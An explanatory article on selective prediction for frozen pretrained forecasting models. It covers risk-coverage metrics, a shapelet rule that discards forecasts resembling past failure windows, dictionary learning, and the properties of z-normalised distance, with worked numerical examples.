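# Flagging unreliable predictions of a frozen model by distance to reference patterns

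## Discarding some predictions of a model that stays unchanged

Selective prediction means using a machine-learning model's output for some inputs and withholding it for others. A hospital might accept an automatic reading of most scans and send the doubtful ones to a radiologist. A grid operator might act on most demand forecasts and leave the rest to a human planner. The rules covered here leave the model unchanged and determine which outputs to withhold by comparing each new input with stored reference patterns, such as stretches of a time series on which the model failed before, or typical examples that it got right.

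### Pretrained models and forecasts

A pretrained model is a neural network that its developers have already fitted to a large body of data and that other people then apply to their own data. Fitting adjusts the network's weights, the numbers (often many millions) that determine its output. In zero-shot use, the user applies the model to unfamiliar data without changing the weights. In fine-tuning, the user continues the training on examples from the new domain, often adjusting only the last layers. *Shapelets-Enriched Selective Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (Tomar, Tirupathi et al., 2026) tests its selection rule on both zero-shot and fine-tuned models. Both count as frozen because adding the rule changes no weights.

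A time series foundation model is a pretrained forecasting model. It takes a context window, the last C observed values of a series, and forecasts the next H values, called the horizon. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas define zero-shot forecasting as this task with no weight updates on the target data. Tomar and colleagues use a context of 512 values and a horizon of 96. For hourly data, that is about three weeks of history and a four-day forecast.

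The steps in between vary, but *$t_0$* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical recent design. The software rescales the context using the context's running mean and standard deviation, so that series measured in megawatts and in dollars end up on a similar scale. It cuts the result into patches of 32 consecutive values, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through layers that mix information across time. A decoder then computes future values at five quantile levels (the outcome should stay below the 0.9 quantile nine times in ten) and undoes the rescaling.

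Tomar and colleagues tested their rule on Tiny Time Mixers (TTM), a small forecaster from 2024. But a later version of TTM still ranked fifth among pretrained models in April 2026 on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, according to *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (2026). In September 2026, Google's TimesFM-3.0 led the zero-shot models on GIFT-Eval in the ranking by Meyer and colleagues. In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) also placed it first in accuracy on at least five of eight structural features, such as trend and seasonality, in every suite they ran.

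These models return a forecast for any context window, including kinds they handle badly, and their own uncertainty estimates do not always indicate when a forecast is unreliable. Michael and colleagues tested an earlier version of TimesFM on second-by-second traffic counts. Its 80% intervals should miss one observation in five, and at a horizon of 10 steps they missed close to that share. At 1,800 steps, the reported calibration error was 0.73, which means the intervals missed roughly 93% of the observations.

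### The predictor and the selection rule

*Soft Dice Confidence* (Borges, Pacheco and Silva, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, which pairs a predictor $f$ with a selection rule $s$. The predictor maps an input $x$ to a prediction $f(x)$, and the selection rule maps $x$ to 1 (accept) or 0 (discard). Usually $s$ accepts when a confidence score $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $t$. Distance to stored failures can serve as $g(x)$ directly because a larger distance indicates higher confidence, but distance to stored successes needs its sign reversed.

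Coverage is the share of predictions that the rule accepts:

$$\phi(s) = \mathbb{E}[s(x)]$$

Selective risk is the average error over the accepted predictions only:

$$R(f,s) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(y, f(x)) \mid s(x) = 1]$$

Here $y$ is the true outcome and $\ell$ is the loss, which for forecasts is often the squared error averaged over the horizon. If the rule accepts every prediction, selective risk equals the model's average loss.

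The risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage over all thresholds, showing the trade-off between them. The area under the curve, AURC, summarizes it in one number, where lower is better. A more accurate predictor lowers AURC even when the selection rule is no better, so a fair comparison of selection rules must use the same predictor.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well a rule detects errors. To compute it, one first labels each prediction a failure or a success, which for forecasts requires a cut-off on the error. AUROC is the probability that the rule rates a randomly drawn failure as more suspect than a randomly drawn success, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for a useless rule and 1 for a perfect one.

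All of these measures depend only on how the score ranks the inputs. For classifiers, Borges and colleagues cite a result by Franc and co-workers showing that, for any fixed classifier and target coverage, no rule beats accepting the inputs on which the classifier's expected error is lowest. The expected error on each input is unknown in practice. A distance can stand in for it, but is a good substitute only to the extent that it ranks inputs in a similar order.

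### Ten forecasts with invented errors

For example, a model might make ten forecasts with squared errors of 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 20. The errors add up to 50, so the average squared error at full coverage is 5.0. The user can do without two forecasts, which leaves coverage at 80%.

Discarding two forecasts at random leaves the mean error unchanged on average. A random pair removes an expected 10 from the total, so the remaining eight have an expected mean of 40/8 = 5.0. Single draws vary widely (discarding both forecasts with an error of 1 raises the mean to 6.0), so the random-discard baseline should be the average over many draws or the expected value. A selection rule that fails to beat this baseline is not identifying the forecasts with larger errors.

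Someone who already knew the errors would discard the predictions with errors of 9 and 20, giving a selective risk of 2.63. No actual rule can reliably match that, because some errors come from events that can't be detected from the context window. An imperfect rule might discard the prediction with an error of 20 but use its other discard on one with an error of 3. Its selective risk would be 3.38, about two thirds of the way from the baseline to the ideal.

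| Forecasts discarded | Mean error of the forecasts kept | Remaining total divided by ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Two at random (expected) | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| The two worst | 2.63 | 2.10 |
| Two chosen by an imperfect rule | 3.38 | 2.70 |

The right-hand column is included because Tomar and colleagues set the error of every discarded forecast to 0, which can make discarding look better than it is. If the total error is still divided by the full number of forecasts, discarding 20% of them at random lowers the average error by 20% without making the remaining forecasts more accurate. The comparison between rules is still valid if the random baseline is scored the same way, but the comparison with the original model is not.

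Suppose the imperfect rule keeps discarding forecasts, in the order 20, 3, 9, 2, 5, 1, 4, 3, 1, 2. Its selective risk is 3.33 at 90% coverage, 3.38 at 80% and 2.57 at 70%. The risk rises slightly at 80% because discarding a forecast that is better than the current average makes the average worse, so a risk–coverage curve does not always fall as coverage decreases. Averaging the selective risk over the ten coverage levels gives a simple version of AURC, which is 2.71 for this rule, 2.19 for perfect hindsight and 5.0 in expectation for random discarding.

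If errors above 8 count as failures, there are two failures and eight successes, which form 16 failure-success pairs. The rule ranks the failure as more suspect in 15 of them, so its AUROC is 15/16, or 0.94. In the remaining pair, it ranks a prediction with an error of 3 as more suspect than the one with an error of 9. Swapping the predictions with errors of 20 and 9 in the rule's order leaves the AUROC at 0.94, but at 80% coverage the rule then keeps the one with an error of 20, and its selective risk rises to 4.75. For forecasts, where a few errors can be much larger than the rest, a high AUROC on its own is weak evidence that the rule lowers selective risk by much.

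### Rules added after training and rules trained with the model

The reject option goes back to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) restates it by assigning a penalty of 0 to a correct answer, 1 to a wrong answer, and a fixed $c$ to an abstention. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering carries an average penalty of $1-p$, so the classifier should abstain when this exceeds $c$. With $c = 0.2$, it answers only when $p$ is at least 0.8. The true $p$ is unknown, so neural classifiers usually use softmax confidence instead, which is the highest class probability the network outputs.

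*SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the later steps. In 2010, El-Yaniv and Wiener formulated the problem using a predictor, a selection function and a risk–coverage curve. Users then specify a coverage or a tolerable error instead of a penalty for abstaining, which is usually easier, although the formulations are mathematically equivalent. In 2017, Geifman and El-Yaniv applied the method to deep networks. They showed how to turn any confidence score of an already trained network into a selective classifier with a high-probability bound on its error, and found that plain softmax confidence was among the best scores.

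Such post-hoc rules take the finished network as given. SelectiveNet was the well-known attempt to do otherwise, building on a proposal for joint learning that Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri had made in 2016. One network body feeds a prediction output and a selection output, and training minimises

$$\hat{r}(f,g) + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat{\phi}(g))^2$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the selective risk on the training examples, $\hat{\phi}$ the coverage on them, $c$ now the coverage that the user wants, and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty for falling short of it. Left alone, this loss would let the network fit a convenient fraction of the data before it had learned useful features. A third output, which serves only during training, therefore repeats the prediction task on every example.

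Joint training helped. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the network misclassified 6.79% at full coverage. At 80% coverage, SelectiveNet reduced the error to 0.86%, compared with 1.05% for a threshold on softmax confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv suggest that a jointly trained network uses no capacity to distinguish between examples it will discard. They also tested SelectiveNet on a regression task, predicting the strength of concrete, where softmax confidence is unavailable because the network outputs a number instead of class probabilities. At 80% coverage, the mean squared error fell from 38.45 to 30.48. The alternative method, which measures how much predictions vary when parts of the network are dropped at random, reached 35.53.

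None of this is possible for someone who cannot retrain the model. A company that buys forecasts through an online service never sees the weights, and one that has had a model audited may not be free to alter it. Tomar and colleagues say that joint training is not feasible for a pretrained foundation model. That seems too strong for models with public weights, since they fine-tune the output layers of TTM themselves and could presumably train a selection output alongside. But the result would be a different predictor with different errors, which the user would have to test again. A selection rule outside the model avoids this. It also makes selection rules easier to compare, as Borges and colleagues point out, since two jointly trained systems may differ because of their predictors rather than their selection rules. Hasan, Abdar and colleagues (2023), in *Survey on Leveraging Uncertainty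 Estimation Towards Trustworthy Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 76 papers on neural networks with a reject option and found that most used post-hoc methods.

### What each part of the data is for

A post-hoc rule still has to learn from examples, and the model's training data are a poor guide to its failures because training has already reduced the errors on them. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this effect on CIFAR-10. A softmax threshold chosen to accept 75% of the training images accepted only 64.16% of the test images, and one chosen to accept 90% accepted 76.41%. The network was more confident about images it had trained on, so the threshold was too strict for new ones. Setting the threshold on separate images fixes this, and those images need no labels if coverage is the only target.

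Validation data are kept out of training and ordinarily used to choose settings such as the learning rate. The shapelet rule of Tomar and colleagues also uses them to find the model's failures. The unadapted model forecasts the validation data, and the rule builds its reference patterns from the windows with unusually large errors.

A distance threshold set on the windows that produced the patterns would probably be too tight and discard fewer new forecasts than intended, because some of those windows lie closer to the patterns than new failures would. This is why the threshold should be set on a calibration set, meaning labelled data used neither to train the model nor to derive the patterns. Tomar and colleagues avoid the need for one by ranking the test windows by distance and discarding a fixed share. Test data should be used only to report coverage and selective risk at the end, since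 trying several thresholds on the test set and publishing the best result turns it into a second validation set.

The usual estimates of coverage and risk assume independent examples, but forecasting windows cut from one series can overlap almost entirely. With 512 values of context and 96 of horizon, two windows one step apart share 607 of their 608 values. A test set of ten thousand such windows therefore provides far less evidence than ten thousand independent examples would, and windows that straddle the border between two splits leak information from one to the other.

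The other complication is the pretraining corpus, which the user did not choose and often cannot inspect. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) cites a 2025 count of 22 such models, which found that roughly 94% of the 401 datasets used to test them had appeared in the pretraining data of at least one model. If the pretraining data included the validation series, the model's errors on that series may be artificially small, and a rule fitted to those errors will have fewer real failures to learn from.

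## Learning reference patterns from validation data

### The shapelet rule from start to finish

The selection rule of Tomar and colleagues learns its patterns from a single pass of the pretrained model over the validation data. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The model forecasts every validation window, and the rule computes the mean squared error of each forecast.
2. The rule keeps the windows whose error exceeds the error cut-off. These are the failures.
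3. From the failures it learns a small set of short patterns, the shapelets.
4. It measures the z-normalised distance from each test window to each shapelet.
5. It ranks the test windows by distance and discards the closest ones, up to the drop percentage (20% in the main experiments).

On daily exchange rates, for example, the rule discarded a window with a steep fall just before a spike, because its distance to the nearest shapelet was only 4.46. It kept another window whose distance was 7.44.

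Learning the patterns requires only the model's forecasts and the values that later occurred, with no hand-labeled windows or access to the model's internals. The patterns must describe the context window, because that is all the user has when the forecast arrives.

The original model makes the validation forecasts even when the rule later selects among a fine-tuned model's forecasts. This is a weakness, because fine-tuning changes which windows a model gets wrong. On the Traffic dataset, which records hourly road occupancy on San Francisco freeways, fine-tuning cut the average test error from 0.1766 to 0.1173. Some of the patterns may therefore describe errors the fine-tuned model no longer makes. Running the fine-tuned model over the validation data as well would take little compute and remove the mismatch.

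### The error cut-off

A validation window counts as a failure if its error exceeds

$$\tau = \bar{e} + \delta \cdot s$$

where $\bar{e}$ is the mean error over all validation windows, $s$ is the standard deviation of those errors, and $\delta$ is a multiplier that the user picks. (The pseudocode of Tomar and colleagues compares $\bar{e}$ itself with $\tau$, which would select nothing for any positive $\delta$, but their text makes clear that they mean each window's own error.)

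For the exchange rates, the mean error was 0.4506 and $\delta$ was 2, which gave a cut-off of 1.6764. The standard deviation must then have been about 0.61. Errors can't be negative, so a standard deviation larger than the mean indicates that a few windows had errors far above the rest.

Setting $\delta$ high leaves few failures to learn from and may exclude whole types of failure, but setting it low admits ordinary windows, so the patterns describe the series in general. Tomar and colleagues used $\delta = 2$ in their main experiments. They observed that values up to 1.5 produced a more diverse set of patterns, with both upward and downward trends.

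The ten invented forecasts from the previous section show how sensitive the cut-off is to extreme values. Their errors ranged from 1 to 20, with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of about 5.5. With $\delta = 2$ the cut-off is 16.0, and only the forecast with an error of 20 counts as a failure. With $\delta = 3$ the cut-off is 21.4, and there are no failures. To include the second-worst forecast, with an error of 9, the user would have to lower $\delta$ to about 0.7. The largest error accounts for most of the standard deviation and so raises the cut-off above the second-largest error.

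In any dataset, at most $1/(1+\delta^2)$ of the windows can lie above the cut-off. This limit is 20% for $\delta = 2$ and 10% for $\delta = 3$, but the actual share is usually much smaller. If the errors followed an exponential distribution, where the standard deviation equals the mean, $\delta = 1$ would select 13.5% of the windows, $\delta = 2$ would select 5.0% and $\delta = 3$ would select 1.8%. A user who wants a predictable number of failures could instead take the 5% of windows with the largest errors.

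Even the number of failed windows overstates the evidence, because the windows overlap. The exchange-rate series has 7,588 daily values. Suppose that a tenth of them, about 759 days, serve as validation data and that contexts may reach back into the training period. That gives 664 windows with a horizon of 96 days. If 5% of them count as failures, there are 33. But a single jump in the exchange rate falls within the horizon of up to 96 consecutive windows, so all 33 failures could come from one event. The patterns would then mostly describe the weeks before that event. It makes more sense to count separate episodes than windows.

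The cut-off also depends on how hard the validation period was to predict. The unadapted model's average error on the exchange-rate test data was 0.0790, less than a fifth of the validation average. If both figures are on the same scale, as they appear to be, the patterns came from conditions much harder to predict than those the model usually faced later.

### Shift-invariant dictionary learning

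Dictionary learning finds a small set of patterns, the dictionary, whose weighted sums approximate the data. In the standard form, each pattern is as long as a data window and has a fixed position. This works poorly for time series because the same dip may occur at the start of one window and near the end of another. The problem is especially severe when windows are cut one step apart, because each shape then reappears in the next window shifted by one step.

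Tomar and colleagues use a version that Zheng, Yang and Carbonell published in 2016, which allows patterns to be shorter than the window and to move. It minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left\| x_i - \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_{ik}\,T(d_k,t_{ik})\right\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\alpha_i\|_1 \quad \text{subject to } \|d_k\|^2 \le c$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $n$ failure windows, with $p$ values each.
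- $d_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ patterns, with $q$ values each, where $q$ is at most $p$.
- $t_{ik}$ is the offset of pattern $k$ in window $i$, a whole number from 0 to $p-q$.
- $T(d_k, t_{ik})$ is the pattern placed at that offset, with zeros everywhere else.
- $\alpha_{ik}$ is the weight of pattern $k$ in window $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the list of all weights for that window.
- $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the absolute weights.
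- $c$ limits the size of each pattern.

The left-hand term measures how badly the weighted patterns reconstruct the failures. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, so each window uses only a few patterns. Without the limit $c$, the solver could reduce the penalty simply by making the patterns larger and the weights smaller.

A toy case has windows of eight values and one pattern of three, $d = (1, 2, 1)$, which can sit at offsets 0 to 5. With no penalty, it reconstructs all three of these windows exactly:

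| Window | Offset | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 4, 2, 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 0 | 3 | −1 |

To place the pattern in the window with the peak of 4, the solver can try each offset and compute the best weight for it. At offset 3, the best weight is 1.33 and leaves a squared error of 13.3. Offset 5 gives the same result by symmetry. At offset 4, a weight of 2 leaves no error. Ordinary dictionary learning with fixed positions would need three patterns of eight values to reconstruct these windows exactly.

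The penalty shrinks the weights towards zero. With $\lambda = 0.6$ they become 0.9, 1.9 and −0.9. With $\lambda = 6$, the weights become 0 in the two windows with small peaks and 1 in the other.

In practice the patterns are unknown too, and Tomar and colleagues find them by gradient descent. Gradient steps can't adjust whole-number offsets, so methods of this kind usually alternate between finding the best offsets and weights for fixed patterns and improving the patterns with those offsets and weights fixed. A pattern of 64 values has 449 possible positions in a context of 512, so a computer can check them all quickly. The result depends on the starting patterns because the problem has many local minima. That is one reason to repeat the learning with different random seeds, and Tomar and colleagues average their results over three.

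Two properties of the objective affect how well the patterns work as references. Each pattern has only one offset per window, so a shape that occurs twice in the same window needs two copies in the dictionary. Convolutional dictionary learning, a related method, lets one pattern appear several times. The objective also doesn't use the size of the forecast error once a window has passed the cut-off, so a window with an error of 1.7 counts as much as one with an error of 17.

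The weights may be negative, as in the last row of the table, so dictionary learning can use one pattern for both peaks and dips. But the z-normalised distance between a peak and its mirror image is large, so a pattern learned mainly from peaks will not flag a dip, even if it helped to reconstruct dips among the failures. Reconstruction also adds several patterns together, whereas the selection rule compares each test window with one pattern at a time. A pattern that mostly corrects another may not resemble anything in the series. Plotting each pattern over the failure windows it helps to reconstruct would reveal such cases.

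### The number and length of the patterns

Three settings remain: the number of patterns $K$, their length $q$ and the penalty $\lambda$. Tomar and colleagues choose them by grid search with three-fold cross-validation on the validation data. They list a few values for each setting and try every combination. For each combination, they learn patterns on two thirds of the data and score them on the remaining third, repeating this so that each third is held out once. Four values of $K$, three of $q$ and three of $\lambda$ would require 108 runs.

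Scoring on held-out data is necessary because a larger set of patterns can always reconstruct the failures it was learned from at least as well as a smaller set. Pattern length also matters because very short patterns match some part of almost any series, while a pattern as long as the window has only one possible offset and so loses the advantage of shift invariance.

Tomar and colleagues do not name the score that the cross-validation optimises. Selective risk on the held-out third, with ordinary windows included, would suit the purpose better than the obvious candidate, reconstruction error on the held-out failures. Reconstruction error rewards patterns that describe failures well, whether or not they help to find them. The folds should also be separate stretches of time, so that overlapping windows do not leak information between folds.

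After the grid search, the rule removes redundant patterns that resemble others in the dictionary. It ranks the patterns by their weights in the $\alpha$ matrix and keeps the top ones. One simple ranking sums each pattern's absolute weights over all failures, which gives the toy pattern a total of 4.

This removes patterns that are rarely useful, but it is a poor way to remove duplicates. If two patterns are identical, splitting a weight of 2 equally between them changes neither the reconstruction nor the penalty, so both may rank high. The ranking also favours patterns from long episodes, which contribute many overlapping windows. *Scalable Discovery of Time-Series Shapelets* (Grabocka, Wistuba and Schmidt-Thieme, 2015) describes an algorithm that clusters candidate patterns by Euclidean distance to avoid duplicates, skipping those close to one it has already assessed. It keeps a remaining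 candidate only if that candidate improves classification accuracy. The clustering would be easy to add to the shapelet rule, but the accuracy test would mean choosing shapelets for a different purpose.

### Shapelets chosen because they separate classes

Tomar and colleagues acknowledge that they use "shapelet" in an unusual sense. Ye and Keogh introduced the term in *Time Series Shapelets* (2009) for a subsequence that separates labelled classes of series. Their main example uses the leaves of stinging nettles and of *Verbena urticifolia*, which people often mistake for a nettle. They convert the outline of each leaf into a series of numbers. Comparing whole outlines works hardly better than guessing, because insect bites and stems of different lengths hide the small differences between the species. The shapelet covers only the place where the stem joins the leaf, at almost a right angle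 in nettles and at a much shallower angle in *Verbena*.

To find it, the algorithm takes every subsequence in the training data as a candidate and measures its distance to every series, at the position where it fits best. It then sorts the series by distance and looks for the split that best divides the classes. The measure of success is information gain, the reduction in entropy:

$$\text{Gain} = I(D) - f_1 I(D_1) - f_2 I(D_2), \qquad I = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

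Here $D$ is the full set of series, $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the series on either side of the split, $f_1$ and $f_2$ are their shares of the total, and $p_c$ is the share of class $c$ within a set. In one of Ye and Keogh's examples, six series belong to class A and four to class B. Five of the A series lie close to the candidate, and the sixth lies further away with all four B series. With natural logarithms, the gain is 0.42 out of a possible 0.67. If the close group had contained three A series and two B series, the same proportions as the whole set, the gain would have been zero.

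A feature that both classes share is therefore useless as a shapelet in the original sense. Ye and Keogh also classified the outlines of heraldic shields. Spanish and French shields both have right-angled top corners, so the algorithm used the semicircular bottom of the Spanish shields to tell them apart.

Dictionary learning on failures would keep the corners. It chooses patterns that reconstruct the failures well, but its objective does not penalize patterns that also appear in successes. If steep falls in an exchange rate precede good forecasts as often as bad ones, a steep fall can still become a failure pattern, and the rule will then discard good forecasts along with bad ones.

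According to Tomar and colleagues, one advantage of dictionary learning is that it finds representative patterns without class labels. But the error cut-off has already labelled the validation windows as failures or successes, so someone could run Ye and Keogh's search on them to look for subsequences that occur in failures and not in successes.

Computing time is no longer a strong objection. A set of 200 series with 275 values each contains about 7.5 million candidate subsequences, and Ye and Keogh estimated that a brute-force search would take three days. Their shortcuts made the search about a thousand times faster in one test. Grabocka and colleagues reported a method 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than the fastest earlier one, on 45 datasets. A more serious concern is that, with millions of candidates and a few dozen overlapping failures, some subsequences will separate the classes by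 luck. Only testing on failures from other periods can identify them. Tomar and colleagues do not compare the two approaches, so it is unclear which would work better on forecasts.

### Averages, learned prototypes and stored examples

Selection rules for classifiers often use other kinds of reference pattern, the simplest of which is the class average. The user passes labelled examples through the frozen network, records an internal layer's output for each (its feature vector), and averages the vectors within each class. For a network with 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the averages take up about 8 megabytes. Computing them requires a class label for every example and access to the internal layer, which an online service may not provide.

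Averaging raw time series works badly because it blurs shapes that occur at different positions. The average of the three toy windows above is roughly (0, 0.3, 0.7, 0, 0, 1, 0.7, 0), which resembles none of them. Forecasts also have no natural classes other than success and failure, and failures may have little in common.

Learning vector quantisation (LVQ) places the prototypes by training. As Fischer, Hammer and Wersing (2018), in *Optimum Reject Options for Prototype-based Classification*, describe it, the user decides how many prototypes there are, each prototype has a class label, and a new input receives the label of the closest one. A common version of the training minimises

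$$\sum_{i}\Phi\left(\frac{d_i^+ - d_i^-}{d_i^+ + d_i^-}\right)$$

where $d_i^+$ is the distance from example $i$ to the closest prototype of its own class, $d_i^-$ is the distance to the closest prototype of any other class, and $\Phi$ is an increasing function. The fraction is negative exactly when the classification is correct. An example at distance 1 from its own class and 3 from another contributes −0.5 before $\Phi$ is applied. Training improves the value by pulling the prototype of the right class closer and pushing the other one away.

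In this work, the prototypes are the classifier. To use LVQ with a frozen forecaster, one could label each validation window a failure or a success and train prototypes for both classes. The objective would then penalise a failure prototype for lying close to successes, which dictionary learning does not do. But these prototypes are as long as the window, so the same shape at two positions counts as two different inputs.

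LVQ also depends on the choice of distance. Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues (2022) note in *Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* that plain Euclidean distance is often unsuitable because some features matter more than others. A popular extension of LVQ learns a matrix of feature weights together with the prototypes. For windows of 512 values, that matrix has 262,144 entries, far more than a few dozen failures could determine reliably.

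The remaining option is to store the examples themselves. A nearest-neighbour classifier does this with its entire training set, and Fischer and colleagues point out that this makes it a prototype model in which every training point is a prototype. Nothing is lost in averaging, so even a failure that happened only once stays in the store. However, a million feature vectors of 2,048 values take up about 8 gigabytes, and the simplest search compares each new input with all of them. Fischer and colleagues mention a method that reduces memory and search time by keeping only a random subset and using the smallest distance to it as an outlier score. It needs no labels, but a small subset would probably miss most of the rare failures.

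Compact patterns can be more accurate than a full store of examples. Ye and Keogh classified the outlines of 175 arrowheads after training on 36. Two shapelets were 80.0% accurate, compared with 68.0% for nearest neighbour, and took about a three-thousandth of the time. On recordings of people drawing a gun or only pointing, the difference in accuracy was just two percentage points. The shapelets were learned using class labels, so these results provide little evidence about patterns learned from failures alone.

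| Reference store | Labels | Memory | Access to the frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure shapelets | True outcomes of the validation forecasts | $K$ patterns of $q$ values | Forecasts only |
| Class averages | A class for every example | One vector per class | Usually an internal layer |
| LVQ prototypes | A class, or failure and success, for every example | A preset number of vectors, plus the matrix if there is one | Outputs only, if the prototypes use raw inputs and failure labels |
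| Individual examples | None to detect unfamiliar inputs, true outcomes to detect failures | Every example or a sample of them | None for unfamiliar raw inputs, outputs for failures, an internal layer for features |

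## Measuring how close an input is to a pattern

### Comparing shapes with the z-normalised distance

The shapelet rule discards the windows closest to a failure pattern, so its decisions depend on how it measures closeness. Plain Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between paired values, mostly compares levels. A steep fall from 100 would be far from a pattern learned from a steep fall from 50. The z-normalised distance avoids this by first rescaling each sequence to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a pattern $a$ and a stretch of data $b$, both with $q$ values, the definition in *QSMP* (2026) amounts to

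$$d(a,b) = \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{q}\left(\frac{a_j-\mu_a}{\sigma_a} - \frac{b_j-\mu_b}{\sigma_b}\right)^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of a sequence and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, computed by dividing by $q$.

This distance is the ordinary correlation coefficient in another form. Write $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ for the rescaled sequences. Expanding the square gives

$$d^2 = \sum_j \hat a_j^2 + \sum_j \hat b_j^2 - 2\sum_j \hat a_j \hat b_j$$

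Each of the first two sums equals $q$, because a rescaled sequence has an average squared value of 1. The last sum equals $q\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $a$ and $b$. The result is

$$d^2 = 2q(1-\rho)$$

For patterns of the same length, ranking windows by distance is therefore the same as ranking them by correlation. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated sequences, $\sqrt{2q}$ for uncorrelated ones, and $2\sqrt{q}$ for perfectly anticorrelated ones.

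The pattern (1, 2, 3, 2) has mean 2 and standard deviation 0.71, so it becomes (−1.41, 0, 1.41, 0). The stretch (10, 20, 30, 20) rescales to the same values, so its distance from the pattern is 0. The stretch (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34), which has a correlation of 0.63 with the pattern, so its distance is $\sqrt{8 \times 0.37}$, or about 1.71.

| Stretch compared with (1, 2, 3, 2) | Plain distance | Correlation | Z-normalised distance |
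|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 20, 30, 20 | 38.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 1.71 |
| 2, 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.83 |
| 3, 2, 1, 2 | 2.8 | −1 | 4.00 |

The first stretch is the furthest by plain distance but the closest by z-normalised distance. Multiplying a stretch by a positive number or adding a constant to it doesn't change the z-normalised distance, so this measure doesn't depend on amplitude or level.

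The identity also shows that interpreting a distance requires knowing the pattern's length. Tomar and colleagues discarded the exchange-rate window at a distance of 4.46 and kept the one at 7.44. If the pattern had 64 values, those distances correspond to correlations of 0.84 and 0.57. If it had 32 values, the correlations would be 0.69 and 0.14. They do not report the length, so a reader cannot tell how closely the discarded window matched the pattern.

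### Sliding a short pattern along a longer window

The third stretch in the table, (2, 3, 2, 1), is the pattern's own shape one step later in its cycle, yet its correlation with the pattern is zero. A fixed comparison would miss most recurrences for this reason. The usual remedy is to compare the pattern with every stretch of the same length in the window and keep the smallest distance:

$$D(a,x) = \min_{0 \le i \le p-q} d\big(a,\,(x_{i+1},\dots,x_{i+q})\big)$$

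where $x$ is a window of $p$ values. In the window (6, 4, 6, 8, 6, 7, 3, 5), the pattern (1, 2, 3, 2) has five possible positions. The distances are 2.83, 0, 2.83, 3.08 and 3.71, so $D$ is 0, and the match begins at the second value. With several patterns, the natural score for a window is its smallest $D$. The software must rescale each stretch separately, as *Time series classification for varying length series* (2019) specifies. Rescaling the whole window once would leave differences in level between its parts.

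Taking a minimum makes accidental matches more likely. In a window of 512 random values, the best match for an equally irregular pattern of 16 values typically has a correlation of about 0.7, compared with about 0.36 for a pattern of 64 values. A close match to a short pattern is therefore weak evidence that the shape has recurred.

The minimum distance also doesn't show where the match occurred. In an hourly series with a context of 512 values, a steep fall three weeks ago and one that ended an hour ago can get the same score, although the second probably matters more for the forecast. To classify series, *Random Dilated Shapelet Transform* (Guillaume, Vrain and Elloumi, 2021) also records the position of each pattern's best match and the number of stretches whose distance to the pattern is below a threshold. A selection rule could record both with almost no extra computation, since it already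 computes all the distances.

### Four cases that strain the measure

Suppose an exchange rate falls from 100 to 90 and 60, then recovers to 70. In another week it moves from 100 to 99.9, 99.6 and 99.7. The second sequence has the same shape at a hundredth of the size, so the z-normalised distance between the two is 0. If a rule uses the first sequence as a failure pattern, it will also discard the forecast made after the second, even though that forecast may be good.

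Mondal, Akbarinia and Masseglia show the same problem on real recordings in *Efficient Algorithms for Knowledge Discovery from Time Series*. Searching a heart trace with plain distance revealed anomalies that z-normalised distance missed. In movement data from sheep, the closest z-normalised matches often came from a completely different range of values.

An alternative, the zero-mean distance, subtracts each sequence's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. Under this distance, the crash and the ripple are 31.3 apart, while a crash of the same size that starts from 200 is still at distance 0 from the original crash. Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, recommend it where amplitude is meaningful and choose between the two distances by their performance on validation data. Guillaume and colleagues use both, giving each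 random pattern an 80% chance of using the z-normalised distance. Changing that probability made only a small difference to accuracy across 40 datasets.

For pretrained forecasters, it may make sense to rescale the whole context once, as many of these models do, and then use the zero-mean distance. This would preserve the large difference in size between a crash and a ripple in the same context, which is also present in the model's input.

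Nearly flat data cause the opposite error, a large distance between stretches that look alike. Dividing by a small standard deviation magnifies whatever noise is there. De Paepe, Janssens and Van Hoecke, in *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile*, drew three pairs of straight lines with different slopes and added the same noise to each pair. From the flattest pair to the steepest, the distances were 7.61, 3.55 and 1.81. They estimate that two noisy copies of one underlying sequence have an expected squared distance of

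$$(2q+2)\,\frac{\sigma_N^2}{\sigma_S^2+\sigma_N^2}$$

where $\sigma_N$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\sigma_S$ that of the underlying sequence. (For pure noise the correlation averages zero, so the identity gives $2q$ instead of $2q+2$, a negligible difference for long patterns.) With 64 values, noise a tenth as large as the signal produces a distance of about 1.1. Noise as large as the signal produces about 8.1, and the rule would treat the two copies as strangers. If the stretch is exactly constant, as when a sensor is stuck, the standard deviation is 0 and the distance is undefined.

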